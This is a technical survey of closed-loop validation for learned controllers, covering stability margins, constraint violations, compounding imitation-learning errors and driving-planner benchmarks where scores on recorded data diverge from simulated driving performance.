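# Closed-loop validation of learned controllers: stability margins, constraint violations and worst-case performance

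## The feedback loop and the quantities measured in it

Closed-loop validation tests a controller together with the physical process it drives. Engineers call that process the plant, whether it is a vehicle, a robot arm, a building or a power grid. The controller reads measurements from the plant and chooses an action, such as a motor torque or a valve position. The action changes the plant, the change appears in the next measurement, and the controller acts again. This cycle is the feedback loop, and it is closed when the controller's actions actually reach the plant. In a learned controller, the rule that turns measurements into actions comes from training and is usually a neural network. Machine-learning researchers call such a rule a policy.

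A household thermostat works on the same principle. It measures the room temperature, compares it with a target (the set-point) and switches the heating on or off. Åström and Murray (2008) note in *Feedback Systems* that the heater and the sensor both lag, so a good thermostat switches off slightly before the room reaches its target to keep the temperature from swinging too far. A switching rule therefore can't be judged without knowing the lags of the room and heater. Feedback can make a plant much less sensitive to outside disturbances and to variation in its own parts, but it can also cause oscillation or runaway behaviour in a plant that was stable without it.

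A rollout is one run of the controller and plant together, from a starting state to a stopping time, in a simulator or on real equipment. The state is the set of numbers, such as positions and speeds, that describes the plant at one moment. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) model the plant in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* as a rule that takes the current state, the controller's action and a disturbance, and returns the next state. A disturbance is any influence on the plant other than the controller's action, such as a gust of wind, a heavier load or an open window. Their formulation also includes constraints, which are limits that the states and actions must stay within.

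### Where the trained part sits

Some learned controllers act at every time step. A network that balances a walking robot may send new motor commands hundreds of times a second, with no lower-level controller to correct a bad one. Developers often train such networks by reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries actions and learns to favor those that earn a higher reward. Others train the network to imitate an existing controller that is too slow to run on the plant's own computer. As Schoellig and colleagues explain, the copy computes its action faster and in constant time, but it only approximates the original, and the error directly affects the plant.

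A learned optimiser works at a slower level. It replaces a numerical optimisation solver and outputs set-points or schedules, such as temperature targets for each floor of a building or output levels for a group of generators. Simpler, faster controllers then act to reach those targets. A learned optimiser is unlikely to make a valve chatter, but it can set a target that the plant cannot reach, or one that causes a limit to be broken when the lower-level controllers follow it. It is still part of a closed loop, because each decision affects the measurements used for the next one.

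In other systems, the network models the plant, and a planner uses it to predict the results of many possible action sequences. The planner picks the best sequence, applies only the first action, takes a new measurement and plans again. Control engineers call this model predictive control. Mistakes in training lead to wrong predictions, which do harm only if they lead the planner to choose a bad action. A small average prediction error is therefore weak evidence of good control, because the error that matters is the error in the states to which the planner steers the plant.

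### Two meanings of "open loop"

Driving and robotics researchers use the term "open-loop evaluation" for scoring a controller on recorded data. For example, a network receives each frame of a recorded drive and outputs a steering angle, which the evaluator compares with the human driver's. The network's output never moves the car, so even if its steering would take the car towards the kerb, the next frame still shows the car where the human driver put it. "Static score" is a less ambiguous name for the result.

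In control theory, an open-loop quantity can include the plant's whole response. Åström and Murray describe cutting the loop and injecting a sine wave on one side of the cut. The wave passes through the controller and the plant and returns to the other side with a different amplitude and a shifted phase. The loop transfer function, L, gives this change at every frequency, with the sign reversed by convention. If the wave returns unchanged, which happens where L equals −1, the oscillation would sustain itself once the ends were rejoined. For a linear system, one whose response scales in proportion to its input, the path of L around the point −1 determines whether the closed loop is stable.

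An open-loop score on recorded data is weak evidence of how the closed loop will behave because it leaves out the plant's response to the controller, but an open-loop transfer function is a standard way to predict that behavior.

### A plant with one number

A very small example is enough to make most of the later ideas concrete. The plant has a single state x, which is its distance from a target, and it moves in steps:

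x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here u is the control action and w is the disturbance. The constraint is |x| ≤ 1. The reference controller, u = −0.7x, pushes back in proportion to the distance of x from zero.

Without control or disturbance, the state grows by a fifth at each step. A start at 0.1 leads to 0.12, then 0.144, and the state passes the limit at step 13. The plant is unstable. With the reference controller the rule becomes

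x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + w(t)

and a start at 0.8 leads to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The loop halves every deviation, including the ones that disturbances cause. If W is the largest disturbance so far, the leftovers of all past disturbances add up to at most W(1 + ½ + ¼ + …), which is 2W. So |x(t)| can never exceed 0.5ᵗ|x(0)| + 2W. The first term is the fading memory of the start and the second is the lasting effect of the disturbance. Schoellig and colleagues give the general form of such a bound under the name input-to-state stability, and they use it for learned systems by counting the model's errors as part of the disturbance.

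### Margins, violations and worst cases

A stability margin is how much the loop can change before it becomes unstable. With a gain k in place of 0.7 in the reference controller, the state is multiplied by 1.2 − k at each step. Deviations die out if this factor is between −1 and 1, so k must be between 0.2 and 2.2. The gain of 0.7 can grow by a factor of about 3.1 or shrink to about 29% of its value before the loop reaches these limits. At that gain, the loop still settles with some oscillation if the measurement reaches the controller one step late, but a delay of two steps makes the oscillation grow without limit.

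Gain, phase and delay margins each measure tolerance to a change in one quantity while the rest stay fixed. Åström and Murray suggest gain margins of 2 to 5 and phase margins of 30 to 60 degrees as reasonable values, but show that such figures can mislead. One of their example loops has a gain margin of 266 and a phase margin of 70 degrees, yet its step response oscillates heavily. The curve of L passes within 0.27 of the critical point −1, closer than the 0.5 to 0.8 they recommend, and a modest simultaneous change in gain and phase would make it reach that point. The disk margin is useful because it allows both to change together.

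Violation measures cover how often the plant breaks a limit such as |x| ≤ 1, how far it goes past the limit and how long it stays there. The violation rate depends on whether it counts time steps or rollouts. If 20 out of 100 rollouts, each 100 steps long, break the limit for one step, the rate is 0.2% of time steps or 20% of rollouts. If each violation lasted 50 steps instead, the rate would still be 20% of rollouts but would rise to 10% of time steps. Neither rate measures how far x went past the limit, so x could have reached 1.01 or 3. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) recommends reporting violations and their severity alongside task success and efficiency, with the variation across repeated runs.

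A plant can also be within its limits when no controller can keep it there. Suppose the actuator in the example could apply at most 0.15. A state of 0.9 respects the limit, but even with full effort in the right direction, the state goes to 0.93, then 0.966, then 1.009. From any state above 0.75, the plant will eventually break the limit whatever the controller does. Schoellig and colleagues therefore define safety through sets of states that the plant never leaves once inside. A rollout that stops too early can show no violations even though the plant is about to fail.

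A worst-case measure is the worst result over a set of starting states, disturbances and plant variations, and it has no definite meaning unless that set is stated. If the example starts at 0 and the disturbance never exceeds 0.4, the state stays below 0.8 and the controller passes. If the set allows disturbances of 0.6, a steady push in one direction drives the state towards 1.2 and the same controller fails.

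### What an average return leaves out

Reinforcement learning researchers usually evaluate a controller by its return, the sum of rewards over a rollout, averaged over many rollouts. The average is a sensible training target, but a controller with a high average return can still have poor stability margins, violate constraints or perform badly in the worst case.

To show the hidden margin in the example, let the score be the average squared distance from the target (lower is better) under random disturbances that are independent from step to step and have variance σ². Another controller, u = −1.2x, cancels the whole deviation in one step and leaves only the newest disturbance.

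| Controller | Average squared distance | Gain increase before instability | Measurement one step late |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.7x | 1.33σ² | 3.1 times | settles |
| u = −1.2x | 1.00σ² | 1.8 times | unstable |

The rival controller scores 25% better, and its worst case on the exact model is also better, since the state never exceeds the largest disturbance. But one step of delay, which a slow sensor or a busy computer could easily add, makes its loop unstable. No number of rollouts on the exact model would reveal this, because the model doesn't include the delay.

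When controllers violate constraints, average cost can favour the wrong one. Schoellig and colleagues simulate a car that must reach a goal across uneven ground under a speed limit, using a planner that learns its model of the ground from data. When the planner relied on the model's average prediction, the car exceeded the limit. When it kept the predicted speed two standard deviations below the limit, the observed violations fell but the cost of the drive rose, so a comparison on cost alone would favour the planner that speeds. Adding data from a stretch of ground that the model had not seen lowered the cost again without violations, which shows that part of the increase was due to the poor model rather than the safety margin.

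Reducing constraint violations does not always lower returns. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) adds a safety filter to a learned controller. The filter changes each proposed action as little as possible to keep the plant within its limits. On CartPole, a standard simulated task with a pole hinged to a moving cart, the filtered controller had no violations and matched or exceeded the returns of the unfiltered one. On simulated locomotion, the filter reduced violations only in some settings. A reader could not infer the violations from the returns in either case.

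Kushwaha and Biron object that subtracting a penalty from the reward for each violation makes the result sensitive to the size of the penalty and generally gives no guarantee for individual steps. Capping the expected total of violations has a related weakness, because a controller can meet the cap with many violation-free rollouts and a few very bad ones.

*ControlHarbor* (2026), a benchmark in which AI coding agents write controllers for simulated plants, provides evidence on how controllers perform when the plant changes. These controllers are designed rather than trained, but measuring their performance poses the same problem. In three of nine sessions with a humanoid robot, the agent's controller covered the required distance and earned at least 90% of the mean return of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. All three controllers failed when the robot had weaker motors. When the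 task required robustness from the start, two of nine sessions produced controllers that passed the full test suite, which a policy trained with varied physics and pushes did not pass. However, another policy, whose training also included extra noise and delay, withstood a separate 100-newton push that the controllers from all nine sessions did not.

### From recorded data to the operating plant

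The tests differ in how much of the real loop they contain. A static score uses only recorded data, so it includes no response from the plant. Margin analysis calculates how much change a mathematical model of the loop, usually a linear one, can tolerate. A proof uses a certificate, a mathematical object whose checked properties establish a claim about every state and disturbance in a stated set. Random simulation runs many rollouts from sampled conditions and counts the failures; *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) reports 150,000 closed-loop experiments of this kind on a single learned controller. Falsification uses a directed search, instead of random sampling, to find a disturbance or scenario that makes the loop violate its specification. Hardware-in-the-loop tests connect the real control computer, or other real equipment, to a plant simulated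 in real time. Physical trials use the real plant, usually under restricted conditions, and monitoring in operation covers the conditions the plant meets in use.

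## Why a score on recorded data does not fix closed-loop behaviour

A controller that works can get the same static score as one that fails. The example plant from the previous section is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), and its reference controller is u = −0.7x. If two training runs produce u = −1.25x and u = −0.15x, both gains differ from the reference gain by 0.55, so at any recorded state x both controllers have a squared error of (0.55x)², or about 0.30x². Their average squared error is therefore the same on every dataset, however large.

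In the closed loop, the gain of 1.25 multiplies the state by 1.2 − 1.25 = −0.05 at each step, so a deviation almost vanishes after one step. The gain of 0.15 multiplies the state by 1.05, so a deviation of 0.01 grows about 130-fold in 100 steps and passes the limit |x| ≤ 1 at step 95. An unstable controller can even score better than a stable one. A gain of 0.19 is closer to the reference than 1.25 is, but it makes deviations grow by 1% per step.

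Squared error is the same whether a push is too weak or too strong by a given amount. If the plant multiplied its state by 0.9 instead of 1.2, both controllers would be stable, and their error at each state would not change.

Both scores can also look excellent because the reference controller is good enough to keep x close to zero, where every gain produces nearly the same action. A bad imitation is therefore hard to detect in the recordings. If the disturbances during recording have a standard deviation of 0.01, the average squared error of each controller is about 0.00004.

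### Plants that look alike until the loop closes

Engineers also use recorded data to build models of the plant, for planners and simulators, and they often judge a model by how well it predicts the recordings. A textbook example shows why a close match can mislead. Åström and Murray, in the chapter *Robust Performance*, compare two plants:

P₁(s) = 100/(s + 1)

P₂(s) = 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²)

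These are transfer functions, in which s stands for differentiation with respect to time. P₁ describes a plant whose output settles at 100 times a constant input and gets about 63% of the way there in the first second. P₂ is the same plant with two extra lags of 0.025 seconds each, which a motor and a sensor might add. Without feedback, the two outputs are hard to tell apart on a graph. *When are two systems similar?*, a worked example from the open-source JuliaControl packages, adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the response of P₁, and the noisy points fit either model about equally well.

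Now close the loop with unit feedback, so that the plant's input is the target minus the output. Deviations in the closed loop follow exponentials e^(st), where s solves 1 + P(s) = 0, and they die out only if every solution has a negative real part. For P₁, the equation is s + 101 = 0. The only solution is −101, so the loop is stable and very fast. For P₂, it is

(s + 1)(0.025s + 1)² + 100 = 0

which expands to

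0.000625s³ + 0.050625s² + 1.05s + 101 = 0

The Routh–Hurwitz criterion is a standard test for stability that doesn't require solving the equation. For a cubic with positive coefficients, the loop is stable only if the product of the two middle coefficients is greater than the product of the outer two. Here the middle product is 0.0532 and the outer product is 0.0631, so the loop is unstable. Solving the equation gives an oscillation of about seven cycles per second that doubles in size roughly every half-second.

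The same test shows that the closed loop with P₂ would be stable if P₂'s constant were below about 84 instead of 100. JuliaControl reduces the feedback gain from 1 to 0.2, which has the same effect as reducing the constant to 20, and gets a stable loop with a gain margin above 4. Whether the missing lags destabilize the loop therefore depends on the controller, so it can't be determined from a prediction error measured without the controller.

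Two plants can also have very different recorded responses but similar closed-loop behaviour. The plant 100/(s − 1) is unstable, so its output grows without bound under a constant input, while the output of P₁ settles. Under unit feedback, however, the closed-loop pole is at −99 for the unstable plant and −101 for P₁, so the two loops behave almost identically.

Control engineers have a distance for comparing plants that will operate under feedback, called the Vinnicombe metric or ν-gap. At each frequency it takes

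|P₁ − P₂| / √((1 + |P₁|²)(1 + |P₂|²))

and keeps the largest value, unless a separate stability condition fails, in which case the distance is 1. The denominator shrinks differences at frequencies where both plants have a very large gain, so the differences that count most are those where the gain is near one. The distance between P₁ and the unstable plant is only 0.02. For P₁ and P₂, Åström and Murray print 0.98 and JuliaControl computes 0.89, which is what the formula gives. Both values are far above the one-third that Vinnicombe recommended as a limit for reasonable robustness. But an engineer who has only a learned model can't calculate its distance from the real plant without information about the real plant at the frequencies that matter, and ordinary operating records may contain little of it.

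### Errors that change the next measurement

In the examples so far, the controller's error follows a fixed rule. A neural network's error usually varies from state to state and is likely to be smallest where training data are plentiful. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a network to predict the action of an expert (a person or an existing controller) from each recorded measurement. Training and scoring both use states that the expert reached, not those that the network's own actions lead to.

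Suppose the reference controller makes the recordings in the example, starting within 0.4 of the target and with disturbances of at most 0.2. The recorded states then stay within 0.4 of the target. A network that outputs −0.7x up to a distance of 0.5 and zero beyond that would have zero error on these data. If a single disturbance of 0.4 arrives when x is 0.3, the state jumps to 0.55. The reference controller would halve this deviation at the next step, but the network outputs zero, so the state grows to 0.66, 0.79, 0.95 and 1.14 over the next four steps.

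A large disturbance isn't necessary, because the network's own mistakes can also carry the plant away from the recorded states. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded the damage for tasks of T steps. Let ε be the probability that the network's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If J is the expected total cost of a controller, then

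J(network) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The T² comes from multiplying two bounds. The chance of making any mistake during the task is at most Tε. After the first mistake, the plant may be in a state the recordings don't cover, so in the worst case every remaining step has a cost of 1, which adds at most T. The product is T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the network makes 0.1 mistakes per task on average when scored on the expert's states, but the bound allows an extra cost of 10 when the network controls the plant.

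This is an upper limit, and error counts in many tasks are far below it, but no tighter limit holds in general. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction problem in which one wrong output makes the following outputs wrong until another error cancels it. With the same numbers, their formula gives about 4.7 mistakes per sequence, nearly 50 times the number expected from the static score.

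Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most uTε if ε is instead the error on the states that the network itself visits. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T. When a mistake is irrecoverable, as when a vehicle goes over an edge, u can be as large as T and the bound is again quadratic in T.

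Their training method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), is designed to reduce this kind of error. It runs the current network in the loop, asks the expert what it would have done in each state the network reached, adds these answers to the dataset and trains again on everything collected. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the networks has an error on its own states close to the lowest that any single network of that type could achieve on the combined data. Ross and colleagues used DAgger to train controllers for a kart-racing game and for *Super Mario Bros.*, where a crash does no damage. On a physical plant, the method requires an expert who can label states that no expert would have reached, and partly trained controllers have to run on the plant. Measuring the error it reduces also requires rollouts, so that error is no longer a static score.

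### Exponential growth with continuous actions

The bounds above count each action as right or wrong, which suits a game with a few buttons. A steering angle or motor torque can take any value, and a network's output will almost never equal the expert's exactly. Nearly every step then counts as an error, so ε is close to 1 and the bounds are useless. For continuous actions, closed-loop behaviour depends on the size of the error and whether the loop shrinks or amplifies it.

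Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that small errors need not stay small even when the plant is stable both by itself and under the expert. Their definition of stability is strict, requiring that if the same plant runs twice from different starts and with different actions, the effect of each difference fades by at least a fixed factor ρ < 1 per step, up to a constant multiple C. The reference loop in the running example meets this definition with ρ = 0.5 and C = 1.

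They construct a family of smooth, deterministic plants and experts, all stable in this sense both with and without the expert. The learning algorithm receives demonstrations of H steps each, doesn't know the plant and can't experiment on it. Some algorithms can reach a small error ε on the expert's states, and ε shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. But for any algorithm that returns what they call a simple policy, there is a plant and expert in the family for which the extra cost in the closed loop is at least a constant times

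1.05^H · ε

until it reaches a ceiling that depends on how steep and how sharply curved the policy may be. A growth of 5% per step is also what the gain of 0.15 produced in the running example, and over 100 steps it again means a factor of about 130.

A policy is simple if its average action varies smoothly with the current state, it uses no memory or clock, and any random noise in it has the same distribution in every state. Most ordinary neural-network controllers with smooth activation functions fit this description, including those that add Gaussian noise of fixed size. The result covers any training method that has no contact with the plant after the data are recorded, including behaviour cloning, methods that infer the expert's goals from the data, and reinforcement learning from recorded data.

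At the centre of the proof is a pair of plants that the demonstrations can't distinguish. With one choice of the parameter in the construction, and with p and q as the two numbers that make up the state, the plants are:

| | Next p | Next q | Expert's action on p | Expert's action on q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 1.5p + 0.75q + u₁ | −0.75p + u₂ | u₁ = −1.5p − 0.75q | u₂ = 0.75p |
| Plant B | −0.875p + 0.75q + u₁ | u₂ | u₁ = 0.875p − 0.75q | u₂ = 0 |

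Both plants settle without control, and each expert brings its own plant to zero in one step. In the demonstrations near the target, p is always zero and both experts apply u₁ = −0.75q and u₂ = 0, so the recordings from the two plants are identical.

A smooth network that has learned this will act approximately as u₁ = ap − 0.75q near the target, where the data don't determine a. In plant A the next p is then (1.5 + a)p, which shrinks only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5. In plant B it is (−0.875 + a)p, which shrinks only if a is between −0.125 and 1.875. No value of a makes p shrink in both plants, and even with the best compromise p grows by about 19% per step.

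Plant A is stable by itself because p pushes q down and q then pulls p back. Copying the expert's −0.75q term without the rest of its action removes this restraint and puts nothing in its place. A controller that did nothing would keep either plant stable but would imitate the expert poorly. The construction starts some demonstrations in another region, where the expert's action is a complicated function of the state, so that the network makes a small error in learning it. This error moves p away from zero, and the loop then amplifies the deviation.

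This is a worst-case theorem about plants designed to be difficult, so it doesn't show that imitation usually fails this way. But it rules out a general guarantee based on small imitation error and a stable plant. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, performance in rollouts worsened during training while the error on held-out expert data fell. A developer who chose the network with the lowest held-out error would have picked one of the worst controllers. Purely random actions did worse than the trained networks at first, but their effects didn't accumulate, and they did better than every learned policy over longer rollouts.

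### What escapes the exponential bound

A simpler example shows which restrictions on the controller matter. Suppose the next state is either ρx + u or −ρx + u, where ρ is a known number greater than 1 but the sign is unknown. Any smooth, deterministic function of the current state acts like a fixed gain near zero, and no fixed gain shrinks the state for both signs. A controller with a clock can alternate between u = −ρx and u = ρx, one of which cancels the state exactly, whichever sign is correct. A controller with memory can work out the sign from the previous step and use the right action from then on.

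Randomness helps if it depends on the state. A controller that chooses −ρx or +ρx with equal probability has an average action of zero, but each choice has an even chance of cancelling the state permanently. Otherwise the state grows by a factor of 2ρ, so a long run of wrong choices is rare but makes the state very large. A controller can also work without randomness or memory if it divides distances from zero into bands and alternates the sign from band to band. A wrong choice then pushes the state outwards until it enters a band where the choice is right. This works only because the rule changes abruptly, and does so infinitely often as x approaches zero.

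These rules are impractical as they stand, but two common techniques in robotics also fall outside the class of simple policies. In action chunking, the network outputs several actions and executes them all before reading the state again. A diffusion policy generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting value, which lets its randomness vary with the state. In the simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, diffusion policies did better than ordinary behaviour cloning, and chunking avoided the exponential growth. They attribute the effect of chunking to the plant's own stability, since errors fade while the network isn't reacting to them. Chunking would be risky on the running example's plant, where any deviation grows by 20% per step until the next correction.

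For policies that are smooth on average but whose randomness may depend on the state, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors also compound, though up to a lower limit. If the plant is stable only with the expert's help, they prove that the closed-loop error can double at every step for any policy, including abrupt, random and history-dependent ones. That proof requires the number of state variables to grow with the logarithm of the task length, so it doesn't apply to a plant with only one state variable. However, it does show that no choice of network can make demonstrations alone sufficient for every unstable plant.

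Better data can help in cases where changing the network cannot. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain behaviour cloning is enough when the expert's states are sufficiently spread out, with a smooth probability density in every direction. Their result also requires that the expert stabilises the plant, that both controllers are smooth, and that the error on expert states is already below a threshold. The closed-loop error is then at most proportional to the static error times the length of the task, plus a term for rare states near the edge of the data. In the example with plants A and B, demonstrations with non-zero values of p would have revealed which plant was present.

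A good expert keeps the plant in a narrow range, so its recorded data tend to cover only that range. Developers therefore add noise to the expert's actions or create examples of recovery from bad positions. In *Are All Vision Models Created Equal?*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2022) created such recovery examples for 21 driving networks, using views from a car that pointed away from its lane. With careful tuning, the networks steered about equally well in simulations of the seasons they had trained on, but all the architectures still had trouble with other seasons and night driving. The next two sections cover the measured relation between static scores and closed-loop results in driving, robotics and buildings.

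### Networks fitted to optimal trajectories

This trouble occurs even when the expert is an optimisation program and every recorded action is the best possible one. Given a starting state, such a program calculates the whole sequence of actions for the task. Developers can run the program from many starting states in advance and train a network to reproduce the actions at any state and time. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025) note in *Progressive Optimal Path Sampling for Closed-Loop Optimal Control Design* that networks trained this way can control badly even when their errors on both training and test data are small.

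The test data don't reveal the problem because they come from the same source as the training data. Testing on held-back optimal trajectories checks whether the network has memorised its examples, but every held-back state still lies on an optimal path. Once the network controls the plant, its path drifts away from the optimal one, and the drift usually grows with time, so late in the task the network may receive states unlike any in either dataset.

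Earlier methods added more training trajectories from starting states that the network found difficult. Zhang and colleagues argue that this leaves the drift untouched, since every new trajectory is again optimal from beginning to end. Their method, progressive optimal path sampling, moves the training data towards the states that the network reaches:

1. Solve for optimal trajectories from a set of starting states and train a network on them.
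2. Run the network from the same starting states, but stop at an early checkpoint.
3. Solve for new optimal trajectories from the states it has reached to the end of the task.
4. Replace the old data after the checkpoint with the new trajectories, and train again.
5. Repeat with a later checkpoint until the checkpoints reach the end of the task.

The dataset stays the same size throughout. The method resembles DAgger, but DAgger collects states along the entire rollout from the first round, when the network may already be far off course in the later part of the task. Running only to the next checkpoint avoids heavy computation on states that a better network would never reach. Each calculation also provides the correct actions for the whole remaining path, whereas the original DAgger obtains them one at a time.

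Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a one-dimensional linear plant with a quadratic cost, their sampling method outperforms both the ordinary approach and DAgger by a factor proportional to the length of the task. They also report large improvements in simulations of a quadrotor landing and a seven-joint robot arm reaching for a target. However, the proof covers only a very simple plant, and the simulations do not guarantee what the trained network will do from a new starting state.

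Their method also requires each state to have one best action. If a pendulum can swing up equally well to the left or the right, the recorded actions disagree, and a network trained on squared error tends towards their average, which may be almost no push. Optimal actions that switch abruptly between extremes are also difficult to learn, because standard networks represent smooth functions much better than jumps, and better sampling does not solve either problem.

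### When a static score carries over

A small error on the expert's states does imply good closed-loop behaviour if the learned loop is known to be stable. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the loop with the learned controller meets their strict definition, with constants C and ρ, and the controller's action changes by at most L times any change in the state, then

extra closed-loop cost ≤ (C/(1 − ρ)) · (2 + L) · (total action error on the expert's states)

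for any cost that changes no faster than the states and actions do. The length of the task no longer appears as a separate multiplier. For the gain of 1.25 in the running example, C is 1, ρ is 0.05 and L is 1.25, so the multiplier is about 3.4. For the gain of 0.15 no suitable ρ exists, because deviations in its loop grow. The formula separates the two controllers that have equal errors, but only by using the closed-loop factor, which the static score doesn't contain.

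Another route is to bound the controller's error at every state the loop can reach. Suppose that a learned controller in the running example differs from −0.7x by at most e at every state within |x| ≤ 1, and that disturbances never exceed W. The next state is then half the current one plus the action error and the disturbance, so its size is at most

0.5 + e + W

If e + W is no more than 0.5, a state that starts within the limit stays within it forever. For example, with disturbances of up to 0.3, an action error of up to 0.2 is safe. Proving this requires no rollouts, because the error bound holds at every state the controller could visit.

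The average error can't replace the maximum in this argument. The average can be 0.01 even when the error is 0.7 in more than 1% of states, and a loop that enters those states may not leave them. A test on the maximum error can also be too strict. The gain of 1.25 fails the test because its error at x = 1 is 0.55, although its loop is stable and settles faster than the reference.

Finding the maximum error takes more than a large test set. If the error can't change by more than twice the change in x, checking it every 0.05 between −1 and 1 takes 41 points, and the error between them can exceed the largest observed value by at most 0.05. The same spacing for a plant with 12 state variables would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ points. Certified imitations of predictive controllers, covered in a later section on proofs, therefore need other ways to bound the error.

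## Driving planners scored on recorded data and in simulation

The examples so far show that a static score can mislead, but not how often. Driving research offers good evidence on this because several groups have scored the same models on recorded drives and in a simulator where the model drives the car. They usually report a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the two scores have no linear relation. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models and equals 1 when both scores put them in the same order. Because lower error is better, a useful error measure should correlate negatively with driving quality, although some papers drop the sign.

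### Forty-five steering networks in CARLA

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) made one of the earliest comparisons between scores on recorded data and driving performance in simulation. They used CARLA, a simulator of towns with traffic and pedestrians. An automated expert that knew the exact map and the position of every vehicle drove for 80 hours. The networks learned to imitate its steering from camera images and a command such as "turn left at the next intersection". The expert's rules also controlled the throttle and brake during the tests, so the results concern steering only. The 45 models differed in their training data, depth, loss function and protection against memorising the data. Each evaluation consisted of 25 trips to a destination.

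The main results come from a town and weather that the networks had not trained on. Among the half of the models with the better static scores, the average squared steering error had a correlation of only 0.39 (ignoring the sign) with the share of trips completed. The correlation was 0.61 for the average absolute error, which gives less weight to large mistakes. Two cruder measures had slightly higher correlations. One sorts each steering angle into left, straight or right and counts the wrong classes (0.65), and the other counts the frames where the error exceeds a set fraction of the correct angle (0.64). Adding up errors over several steps to approximate the car's drift from the recorded path did not improve the correlation.

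Changing the recorded data helped more. When Codevilla and colleagues added noise to the expert's actions in the test recordings, the correlation of the squared error rose from 0.39 to 0.54. When they included images from two side cameras, facing 30 degrees left and right, it rose to 0.77. A side camera records roughly what the front camera would see if the car had turned away from its lane, so including these images makes the static score cover some states outside the expert's path.

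These correlations probably understate the relation across all possible models, because a success rate from 25 trips has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points and discarding the worse half leaves models that are more alike. But developers also choose among similar candidates with limited tests. Codevilla and colleagues simulated this by checking six training choices in two towns, for 12 decisions. The model with the lowest squared error drove best in 6 of the 12, compared with four or five expected from choosing at random. The model with the lowest error relative to the correct angle drove best in 10.

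Networks with similar prediction errors could drive very differently. In the new town, two networks with the same squared error of 0.0066 completed 4% and 56% of their trips. In another pair with similar accuracy, one network crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. A large steering error during a single turn can cause a crash but hardly changes the average error over hours of driving.

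The closed-loop measures were also inconsistent with each other, so no static score could have matched all of them. The average share of the route completed had a correlation of only 0.44 with the distance driven between infractions.

### Human-like plans and safe driving on nuPlan

Many newer systems are planners, which output the path the car should follow over the next few seconds and leave steering and speed to a simpler controller. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The benchmark's static score measures how closely the planned path matches the human driver's over eight seconds. Its closed-loop score comes from 15-second simulations in which the planner drives. It combines progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance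 and comfort, and usually drops to zero if the car causes a collision with another vehicle or leaves the road.

All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better:

| Planner | Type | Static score | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
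| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM | rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | rules, with learned later path | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human path | none | 100 | 94 | 80 |

Across the first six planners, the rank correlation between the static score and the score in reactive traffic is −0.77. Here a negative value is bad, because both scores should be high. IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, is a car-following rule more than twenty years old. It follows the centre of a lane and sets the acceleration to

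a(1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²)

where v is the speed, v₀ the target speed, s the distance to the vehicle ahead and s* the desired distance. The car accelerates until it nears its target speed or the vehicle in front. If this rule takes a different lane from the human driver, its static score is poor even when the drive is safe.

PDM-Open fails in the opposite way. It is a small neural network that predicts the path from the car's own motion and the centre line of the route, without information about other vehicles. In a version without the centre line, adding the past two seconds of motion raised the static score from 69 to 72 but lowered the score in reactive traffic from 51 to 38. Continuing the past motion is a good prediction in a recording because a human was driving and following the road. In the closed loop, the past motion includes the network's own errors, and continuing those can take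 the car off the road.

A static score can also measure parts of a planned path that have no effect on the car. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of each path before the planner makes a new one. Dauner and colleagues built PDM-Hybrid by keeping the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's path and using a network to correct the rest. The static score rose from 42 to 84, while the closed-loop scores stayed the same.

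The table doesn't show that rule-based planners generally drive better than neural networks. Every planner received exact maps and the exact positions of other vehicles, which suits rule-based planners. PDM-Closed also simulates 15 candidate paths and picks the best using a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's closed-loop score. Karnchanachari and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards learning-based planning*, which describes the benchmark, that IDM may have an unfair advantage because the simulator's reactive traffic follows a similar rule. That similarity can't explain much of IDM's lead, since IDM scored 76 even in replayed traffic.

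Camera-based planners have a similar weakness on nuScenes, another set of recorded drives. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that planners could reach state-of-the-art scores on this recorded data from the car's own status, such as its speed, without camera input. The paper partly attributes this to the dataset's imbalance. *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 75% of nuScenes is trivial straight driving.

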